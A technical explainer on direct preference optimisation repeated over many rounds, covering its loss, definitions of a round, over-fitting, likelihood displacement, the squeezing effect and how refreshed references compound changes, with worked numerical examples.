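# Over-fitting and loss of fluency when direct preference optimisation is repeated for many rounds

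## How DPO works and what counts as a round

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to human judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. DPO needs no separate reward model. It is still used. For example, the Japanese group LLM-jp applied it to models of 8 and 32 billion parameters directly after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

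Developers often repeat DPO, with new comparisons each time. A few repetitions can improve a model a good deal, but in some runs the answers then grow long or repetitive, or their quality on new prompts falls. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists text degeneration among the risks of prolonged training. Reports of these problems are hard to compare because people use "a round" for several different procedures and "getting worse" for several different failures.

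### From preference pairs to the loss

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt *x* and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the common names "chosen" for the better response ($y_w$, with *w* for winning) and "rejected" for the other ($y_l$). The language model being trained, called the policy and written π, gives every possible response *y* a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words).

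DPO assumes that a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ lies behind the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952, the chance that a judge picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

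A developer who knew the reward could simply train the policy to maximise it. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why that goes wrong: the policy that maximises a reward outright is typically deterministic, and one that maximises a reward for safety tends to refuse everything. RLHF and DPO therefore share an objective with a second term, which holds the policy near a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model:

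$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference. Beta (β) controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference.

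This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. To show that no other policy does better, we can solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is at its maximum, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

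To see the effect of β, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. With β = 0.1, it gives the last response more than 99.9%.

For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since the sum runs over every possible text. DPO avoids it. Solving for the reward gives

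$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and because $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training in the place of π* and looked for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The resulting loss, averaged over pairs, is

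$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is a response's implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and the reference's. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every margin is initially zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the chosen response's probability and halving the rejected one's gives a margin of 0.14.

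Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate, a problem that repeated training can also cause. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so this margin can grow even while both responses lose probability. The loss also does not measure the KL divergence directly. It uses the reference model's probabilities only for the two responses in each pair, and has no term for the other texts that the model might write.

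### What a round consists of

The original outline of DPO goes through its steps once. The reference model generates two responses per prompt, people choose the better one, and training minimises the loss on those choices. Later in 2023, Xu, Lee and colleagues repeated this process in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, under the name Iterative DPO. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human comparisons. The resulting model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further instructions, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst of each four became a new pair. Training on the old and new pairs together raised the win rate against a fixed OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%.

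A round means generating responses, labelling them, pairing them, training, and replacing the old policy with the new one. The cycle has barely changed since. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), the current policy writes several responses per prompt, a preference model picks the most and least preferred, and DPO trains on that pair. Labels can also come from other sources. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the policy graded its own responses out of five. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the labels came from checking final answers to maths problems against the answer key.

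Not all repeated training counts as a new round in this sense. An extra epoch, or full pass over the dataset, trains the policy on the same pairs again. Xiao and colleagues describe sDPO, which splits an existing dataset into portions and trains on each in turn, using the policy from one portion as the reference for the next. This updates the reference but not the responses, which all come from the original dataset. The pairs keep up with the policy as it changes only if the current policy generates new responses.

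Pang and colleagues used a variant of DPO with an extra loss term that directly raises the probability of chosen responses. Their model got 73.1% of grade-school maths problems right after one round, 74.8% after one round with twice as many pairs, and 78.0% after two rounds. The second round therefore improved accuracy more than doubling the number of pairs from the original model did. *AIPO* (2024) held the total amount of data constant and varied how much each round received. Iterating improved performance there too, but it also made the policy exploit length more.

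Neither comparison shows which change helped, because a new round usually changes several things at once. For each round, the developer chooses a model to start training from, a model to serve as the reference, and a model to write the responses. Pang and colleagues used the previous round's policy for all three. Xiong and colleagues restarted training from the initial model each round and always used it as the reference. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, keeps the SFT model as the reference but starts each round from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time with no visible loss of performance.

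Of these choices, the reference affects drift most directly. With a fixed reference, the penalty always measures distance from the original model, whereas a refreshed reference changes between rounds. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a two-round project that trains a model to explain the internal features of other networks, the second round's penalty measures distance from the first round's policy, and its loss has no term for distance from the SFT model. Xiong and colleagues wrote that an early method of this type resembles, in theory, optimising the reward with no KL penalty.

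The number of rounds can therefore be misleading. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used six rounds for Llama 3. Annotators compared responses from two different models. Each SFT stage started again from the pretrained model, and DPO then trained the new SFT model, mainly on the latest batches of comparisons. Six of these rounds do not apply six successive DPO updates to the same weights, whereas six rounds of Pang and colleagues' method would.

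### Four ways of getting worse

A policy over-fits when it improves on its training pairs but stays the same or gets worse on pairs it has not seen. For example, a policy might come to rank 99% of its training pairs correctly while its accuracy on held-out pairs falls from 70% to 64%.

Over-optimisation is a fall in true quality as the policy moves further from the reference, even though the training objective still improves. For example, a policy may learn from its preference pairs that thorough answers are preferred. When a user asks for the boiling point of water, it first answers "100 °C at sea level", later adds a useful remark about altitude, and eventually writes six paragraphs on the history of the thermometer.

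Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured over-optimisation on a summarisation task with three model sizes and seven values of beta. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. The least constrained policies did best a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before any pair had been repeated, so repeated exposure to the same data cannot account for the decline. It therefore makes sense to distinguish over-optimisation from over-fitting, although the literature often uses the terms interchangeably.

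Loss of fluency makes the text itself repetitive, ungrammatical or incoherent, as in "Water boils at 100 at 100 degrees degrees the boils of water." Meta saw this problem in Llama 3, whose responses could end in "tail repetition" or stop abruptly. The developers suspected that the cause was special formatting tokens that appear in both chosen and rejected responses, because the loss pushes the probability of these tokens up and down at the same time. They therefore excluded the tokens from the loss.

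A model can lose diversity and still write fluent sentences. In the extreme case, called entropy collapse, the model puts nearly all its probability on very few responses. Fifty requests for a poem about autumn could then return fifty copies of the same poem, though that poem may be good.

### What the usual scores capture

Most studies of repeated DPO report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the policy's response to an opponent's. A win rate means little unless the reader knows who the opponent was. Xu and colleagues' 53.6% was against an older OpenAI model, whereas Yuan and colleagues' final model won 20.4% against the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Some studies convert wins into Elo points, the scale used in chess. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found a gap of 295 points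 between the best and worst DPO settings for a 4-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to an 84.5% chance that the best beats the worst. The worst settings left the model rated below the SFT model it started from.

In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of summaries with those of people. On the DPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, and people agreed with one another 65% of the time. But with a simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so a run that is becoming repetitive might score higher because of this bias. Adding a second judge only partly helps. The two judge models used by Mahadik and colleagues ranked DPO settings almost identically for all but the smallest policy, but they could still share a bias.

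A length-controlled win rate corrects for one such bias. It uses a statistical model of the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one factor, to estimate how often the policy would win if both responses were equally long. The correction can be large. With one configuration of the judge, the final model in *RLHF Workflow* had a plain win rate of 45.4% and a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%. The correction does not account for empty phrases and repetition within a response of normal length.

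Held-out DPO loss is a poor guide to model quality, even though it is the obvious check for over-fitting. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the settings with the lowest held-out loss, the resulting models' chat scores were on average 62% of the way from the best score to the worst.

Fluency has to be measured separately. For judged coherence, a person or a model rates whether the parts of a single response fit together, regardless of whether it is correct or helpful. Repetition rates can be calculated without a judge. Xu and colleagues counted three-token sequences that recur within a response or copy the prompt, and found 0.9 per response in human text against 15.2 for a small model, GPT-2, after supervised fine-tuning. This count misses garbled text that doesn't repeat. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under an ordinary language model, catches some of that text, but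 repetitive text can also score well on it.

Entropy, the average of −log π over the policy's own responses, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. In the three-response example it is 1.03 under the reference, 1.00 under the best policy for β = 1, and less than 0.001 for β = 0.1. In the last case nearly all the probability is on one response, and the entropy would be the same whether that response was excellent or gibberish.

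## Theory of a single round and why both responses can lose probability

A single round of DPO can lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The form of the loss makes displacement possible, but explaining why it occurs also requires analysing the gradients, and researchers disagree about where the gradient updates move the lost probability.

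### The loss depends only on the margin

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −50. If training moves the chosen response to −40 and the rejected one to −60, their implicit rewards are 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.1 × (−10) = −1. The margin is then 2, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.127.

Training might instead move them to −60 and −80. The implicit rewards are now −1 and −3, which again gives a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. But the chosen response is now about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely than under the reference.

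The gradient is the same for both outcomes. If *m* is the margin, the derivative of the loss is −β(1 − σ(*m*)) with respect to the chosen log-probability and +β(1 − σ(*m*)) with respect to the rejected one. Here these derivatives are −0.012 and +0.012, so a chosen response that has lost probability gets no larger gradient to raise it again.

Even in the good case, the policy gives the exact chosen response a probability of only e⁻⁴⁰, so nearly all of its probability is on responses outside the pair.

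### Many policies fit the same data

In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues proved that the training pairs leave the probability of all this other text undetermined. Take a vector with one entry for every possible prompt and response, holding log π − log π_ref. For each training pair, define a second vector $q_i$ with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

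$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top}(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The matrix *Q* has the $q_i$ as its rows. Any change *u* to the log-probabilities with *Qu* = 0 leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. There are many such changes because *Q* has far more columns than rows.

Given a policy that minimises the loss, we can choose a *u* with *Qu* = 0 that lowers the log-probabilities of responses in the data. The simplest choice subtracts the same constant from all of them. The probabilities then add up to less than one, so we give the missing amount to a response that appears in no pair. Its column in *Q* contains only zeros, so this changes no margin either. The result is another minimum, with more probability on an unjudged response. Different constants give infinitely many such minima.

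Their smallest example has one prompt, three responses and two comparisons of the first two responses, with opposite preferences. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore minimise the loss, but so do (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and, as a limit, (0, 0, 1), where the model always gives the response that was never compared.

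Rafailov and colleagues use the contradiction to satisfy the proof's condition on *u*, which they describe as the harder one to meet, but subtracting a constant from both responses satisfies it for any pair. The contradiction is useful because it gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin. With only the first comparison, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and no policy would minimise it exactly. Both responses could still lose probability.

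The proof identifies policies that fit the data equally well but does not show which one training will reach. A network that starts at the reference policy and takes small steps could stop well before it moves much probability to unseen text. The result also depends on sparse data. If comparisons linked all the possible responses to a prompt, they would determine every ratio between those responses' probabilities, and only one policy would fit.

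### Near-certain preferences weaken the KL penalty

The margin, which the loss does control, can also grow too large. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered a case where judges always prefer the first of two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the best policy then gives the second response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

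The penalty weakens as judges' preferences approach unanimity. If 80% of judges prefer the first response, the reward difference is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds between the two responses by 4. If 99.9% prefer it, the factor is 999. A smaller β makes these factors larger. At β = 0.1, the 80% preference multiplies the odds by about a million.

Small datasets make preferences look more certain than they are. If the true preference is 80%, three independent judges will all agree on the better response 51% of the time. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out, datasets commonly record only two responses per prompt, and the reward difference that best fits a single comparison is infinite. The loss on that comparison falls from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, but never reaches zero. If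 many labels were split 80 to 20, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of 1.39 and rise beyond that.

This is over-fitting in the strict sense, because training fits the policy to one judge's verdict as if it were certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF over-fits less because developers regularise the separate reward model, which keeps it from assigning the infinite rewards that the labels imply. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this regularisation. In practice, the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and developers stop after a finite number of steps, so margins stay finite. Their size depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

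Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with a squared error. The target for the difference between the two log-ratios is 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. This finite target keeps the KL penalty effective even when every label agrees. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO, like DPO, controls only the relation between the two responses. In the earlier example, log-probabilities of −47.5 and −52.5 give zero IPO loss, and so do −60 and −65. IPO therefore reduces over-fitting when labels are near-certain, but it does not rule out likelihood displacement.

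Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique optimum, but they assumed that the sampled pairs can include every response the reference could produce. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar assumption to derive an explicit formula for the optimum. No real preference dataset covers every possible response.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, because the IPO target is a margin relative to the reference model. For example, if the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −60 to the chosen response and −50 to the rejected one, a target of 5 narrows the gap from 10 to 5, which leaves the rejected response about 150 times as likely.

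### Similar responses and the CHES score

The gradients depend on how a language model computes the probability of each possible next token. The network turns the text so far into a vector *h*, called the hidden embedding. Each token *z* in the vocabulary has an output vector $W_z$, and its score, or logit, is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

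Razin and colleagues began with one prompt and two responses of a single token each. The difference between the two log-probabilities is $(W_+ - W_-)\cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's final hidden state, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. Training increases this difference by moving $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$. This changes the logit of every token $z$, including tokens in neither response, by an amount proportional to $W_z \cdot (W_+ - W_-)$.

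Suppose the output vectors are single numbers that measure negation, with 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves *h* in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. A step of size 1 changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +1. If the probabilities were 80%, 10% and 10%, they become 51%, 2% and 47%. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but both have lost probability to "Yes". Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models, where training on "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

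The example leaves out one effect. Training also changes the output vectors of the two tokens, which always favours the chosen one. Its probability falls only if the movement of *h* outweighs this. According to their theorem, the pressure on the chosen token is more negative when the following quantity is larger:

$$W_+\cdot W_- \;+\; \sum_{z \neq +,-} \pi(z\mid x)\; W_z\cdot(W_+ - W_-)$$

The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors, and the second is large when the output vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction *h* moves.

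In a longer response, each token depends on a different hidden embedding, since the text before it is different. The theorem then gains further terms, which are inner products between the embeddings in the chosen response and those in the rejected one, and among the chosen response's own embeddings. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to 1. This gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

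$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_+\cdot H_- \;-\; \lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

Here $H_+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts more displacement. If $H_+$ is (2, 1) and $H_-$ is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If $H_-$ is instead (−1, 2), the score is 0 − 5 = −5, and the chosen response is more likely to gain probability.

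Because of the simplified coefficients, the score is better suited to ranking pairs than to predicting the size of a fall. It is also sensitive to length. For Llama-3-8B on one common dataset, more than 99% of the inner products between the two responses' embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted it for length when they used it to filter data. For two single-token responses the score is always zero, because both tokens depend on the same hidden embedding, so it cannot account for the "No" and "Never" case, where the fall is due entirely to the output vectors.

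The theory treats every hidden embedding as a parameter that training can adjust freely, and it assumes infinitely small steps. In a real network, embeddings depend on shared weights, so changing one changes others. The main theorems also cover only a single training pair. An extension to several pairs shows that other examples can lower a chosen response's probability, most obviously when the same response is rejected in another pair, but sometimes even when the preferences are distinct.

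### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced the loss of probability to the softmax itself. They held the hidden embedding fixed and let training change only the output vectors. Suppose a gradient step lowers the probability of one token *y*. If *s* is the effective size of the step and $p_i$ the current probability of token *i*, the logits change by

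$$\Delta z_y = -s(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to the probability its token already has. After the softmax, the new probability of each token is

$$p_i' = p_i\,\frac{e^{\Delta z_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta z_j}}$$

A token gains probability only if its factor $e^{\Delta z_i}$ exceeds the average in the denominator. The most likely token other than *y* always gains because it has the largest factor, and *y* always loses because it has the smallest. The other tokens can gain or lose. Ren and Sutherland use the term "squeezing effect" for the resulting transfer of probability to the most likely token other than *y*.

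The table gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens and *s* = 1. Its last column shows the result of a full preference update, which raises C and lowers D in the same context.

| | Before | Lower D only | Lower A only | Raise C, lower D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Token A | 70.0% | 80.3% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| Token B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% | 17.4% |
| Token C | 9.0% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 21.3% |
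| Token D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Lowering the probability of D frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains more than ten. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. Lowering the probability of A, which was already likely, instead spreads probability over B, C and D.

The squeezing effect should therefore be strongest when the policy already gives the rejected response a low probability, as often happens when another model wrote it. Pairs that the current policy has just generated should cause less squeezing. Ren and Sutherland also suggest that a policy squeezed towards its most likely tokens may start repeating phrases. This link to loss of fluency is a hypothesis, since the most likely tokens could also form a fluent answer.

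DPO partly limits its own updates by giving pairs less weight as their margin grows, from 0.5β at a margin of zero to 0.12β at a margin of 2. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that this reduction is often too small for "easy negatives", the rejected responses to which the model already gives low probability. It attributes squeezing to a poorly regulated gradient on the rejected responses rather than to an inherent flaw in learning from preferences.

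### Why paired updates do not simply cancel

The table's last column shows a problem with this explanation. When one update raises C and lowers D in the same context, the two sets of $s\,p_i$ terms cancel, so only the logits of C and D change, and A loses probability. Razin and colleagues raised this objection, and Ren and Sutherland accept that the effects cancel when the contexts are identical.

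Ren (2025) revised the argument in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, noting that two responses share a context only until they first differ. For example, if the preferred response is "Water boils at 100 °C" and the rejected one is "Water freezes at 0 °C", the context is the same when the model chooses between "boils" and "freezes", so the updates cancel as in the table. After that, training raises the probability of "at" following "Water boils" and lowers it following "Water freezes". These contexts have different hidden embeddings, so the updates no longer cancel completely, and squeezing can build up over the remaining tokens and over many training steps.

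Ren adds that raising chosen responses and lowering rejected ones have different effects when repeated. Many continuations of a sentence may be acceptable, so raising the chosen ones spreads probability across them, whereas lowering rejected tokens tends to move probability to the same few tokens that were already most likely. Ren supports this with a small simulation, while the one-step squeezing result has a proof.

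### Where the explanations agree and compete

The two theories have more in common than their different terms suggest. When training changes the output vectors in one context, it also changes the logits in another, in proportion to the inner product of the two contexts' hidden embeddings. Training against the rejected response therefore affects the chosen one more when their embeddings are similar. The first term of the CHES score measures this similarity, and the second measures how strongly the chosen response's own updates reinforce one another.

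The two explanations differ most clearly on single-token responses. The chosen and rejected tokens then have the same context, so squeezing cancels out and the fixed-embedding model predicts that the chosen token will gain probability. But Razin and colleagues found large falls in the chosen token's probability when they trained on single-token pairs. Their explanation can account for these falls because it allows the hidden embedding to change, which Ren and Sutherland's derivation does not.

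The two effects also shift the lost probability to different tokens. Squeezing favours the token that was already most likely under the policy, whereas a moving embedding favours tokens that point in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, even if they were unlikely before. Razin and colleagues say it is hard to describe in general which kinds of full-length response will gain probability.

Pairs with very different embeddings show why both explanations are needed. If $H_+$ and $H_-$ are at right angles, the CHES score is low and the chosen response should gain probability. Squeezing can still occur in the rejected response's contexts, where the policy concentrates probability on the most likely continuation. A run's outputs could therefore become less diverse without any likelihood displacement.

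*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) offers a third explanation. It differentiates the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, π₊ and π₋, and finds that the gradient on the rejected response is π₊/π₋ times the gradient on the chosen one. If π₊ is 0.1 and π₋ is 0.001, it is 100 times as large. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the gradient on the chosen response shrinks, and probability spreads to responses outside the dataset.

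This imbalance depends on which variable the loss is differentiated with respect to. The two derivatives are always equal in size with respect to log-probabilities, as the margin example showed, and a network's logits act on log-probabilities directly. The fading gradient therefore cannot by itself explain why the chosen response's probability falls. Yan and colleagues add that chosen and rejected responses often share tokens and patterns, so suppressing the rejected response also suppresses the chosen one. This is an informal version of the similarity argument.

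Like squeezing, the wide dispersion they predict allows unseen responses to gain probability, but it would raise the policy's entropy, whereas squeezing would lower it. Measuring entropy alongside the log-probabilities of the training pairs could show which is happening.

### When falling probability is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. For example, it is benign if "100 °C at sea level" loses probability to "At sea level, 100 °C", because the two answers mean the same thing.

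A large fall in a response's probability can come from small changes per token, because the token probabilities multiply. In the margin example, the chosen response's log-probability falls from −50 to −60, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely. If the response has 200 tokens, their average probability (the geometric mean) falls only from 78% to 74%, and the model may still write something very similar.

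Some fall is even to be expected when the reference has learned to imitate the chosen responses. Rafailov and colleagues repeat an argument from earlier work by four of them. If SFT on the chosen responses has made the reference's own outputs resemble them, we can approximate an average over chosen responses by an average over the reference's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] \;=\; -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

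The left side is the average implicit reward of the chosen responses. It starts at zero and must fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference, because a KL divergence is never negative. This divergence averages over the reference's outputs, whereas the penalty in the training objective averages over the policy's. The identity describes an average, so individual chosen responses can still gain probability.

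The approximation can fail if SFT used unrelated text, because the reference model's outputs may then look nothing like the chosen responses. It is also inexact when a judge picks the better of two responses generated by the reference model, because the chosen responses are better than the model's typical output.

Even then, the chosen responses can lose probability under the best possible policy. In the earlier example, the three responses have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a Bradley–Terry judge chooses between two responses drawn at random from the reference. The average log-probability of the winners is 0.08 lower under the exact best policy for β = 1 than under the reference, and 8.9 lower for β = 0.1. Many winners were the better of two poor responses, and the best policy moves their probability to the response with the highest reward.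 Quality still improves, although at β = 0.1 the policy loses nearly all its diversity.

Trained models show a partly similar pattern. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the probability of held-out chosen responses and found that win rates rose and then declined, as they did when plotted against KL divergence.

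## Theory of many rounds and how updates add up

A single round of DPO can move the policy only a limited distance from the reference model, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the reward and β. A second round on the same preferences has the same optimal policy if it keeps the original reference, but applies the factor again if it uses the first round's optimal policy as the new reference.

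### Refreshed references compound the change

Suppose that every round reaches its optimum and that the reward *r* stays the same. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before any DPO, the first round gives

$$\pi_1(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where ∝ means "proportional to" and leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With a refreshed reference, $\pi_1$ takes the place of $\pi_0$ in the second round, so the exponential enters twice. After *T* rounds,

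$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{\,T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the best policy for a single round with β divided by *T*. Four refreshed rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same target policy as one round at β = 0.025. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove the result for a related method that uses supervised training on weighted samples. That method fits the same optimal policy as DPO, so the algebra also applies to DPO.

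With a fixed reference, every round has the same optimum, $\pi_1$, whether training starts from the original model or from the previous round's policy. New responses and labels do not change this optimum, but they can make the estimate of it more accurate.

Suppose the original model writes an odd response 1% of the time and ordinary text otherwise. A labeller wrongly gives the odd response a reward 1 higher than ordinary text, and β is 0.5. Each round with a refreshed reference multiplies the odds of the odd response by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. The table compares this with the results of using a fixed reference and an equal geometric mixture, which averages the log-probabilities of the original model and the latest policy.

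| Probability of the odd response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refreshed reference | 1% | 6.9% | 35.5% | 80.3% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Equal mixture | 1% | 6.9% | 16.9% | 25.1% | 30.0% | 35.5% |
| Fixed reference | 1% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

With the mixture, the total change has a limit because each new reference keeps only half of the change so far. If each round adds 2 to the log-odds, the total change is 2 after one round, 1 + 2 = 3 after two and 3.5 after three. It approaches 4, which is the change from two fully refreshed rounds. If the reference keeps a share α of the change instead of half, the limit is 1/(1 − α) times the change from one round. At α = 0.9, this equals the change from ten fully refreshed rounds.

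The size of the change in early rounds is a poor guide to later ones. In the refreshed row, the odd response gains about 6 percentage points in the first round, 29 in the second and 45 in the third. Shu and colleagues show that the average reward along this path rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy, which here is greatest when the odd response makes up half the output. Starting out rare delays a response's rise, but only a probability of exactly zero prevents it. A response that begins at one in a billion passes 50% in the eleventh round.

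The same compounding helps when the reward is right. Suppose the 1% response is the best one, and a developer draws sixteen samples per prompt. If all sixteen come from the original model, the chance of seeing the response at least once is 15%. If four come from the latest policy in each of the four refreshed rounds, the chance is more than 99.9%. Shu and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue for refreshing. They also point out that several moderate steps can replace one aggressive step. Four refreshed rounds at β = 2 have the same final optimum as one round at β = 0.5, and their later samples come from better policies. A developer who refreshes the reference can therefore offset the compounding by raising β in proportion to the planned number of rounds.

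### Earlier rewards stay in the policy

In practice the labels change from round to round, since they apply to new responses. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a more general formula for this case. Without the momentum term that they add to DPO, it becomes

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\; \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_T(x,y)\big)\Big)$$

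where $r_t$ is the implicit reward that the policy learns in round *t*, measured against that round's reference. Each $r_t$ is β times the log of the ratio between the new policy and the old one, so the intermediate policies cancel when we add them up. The formula therefore holds whether or not a round reaches its optimum.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, derive the same sum for models that take images as well as text. They train on easy, medium and hard pairs in turn, update the reference model between stages, and present the accumulation as a benefit because each stage builds on the last.

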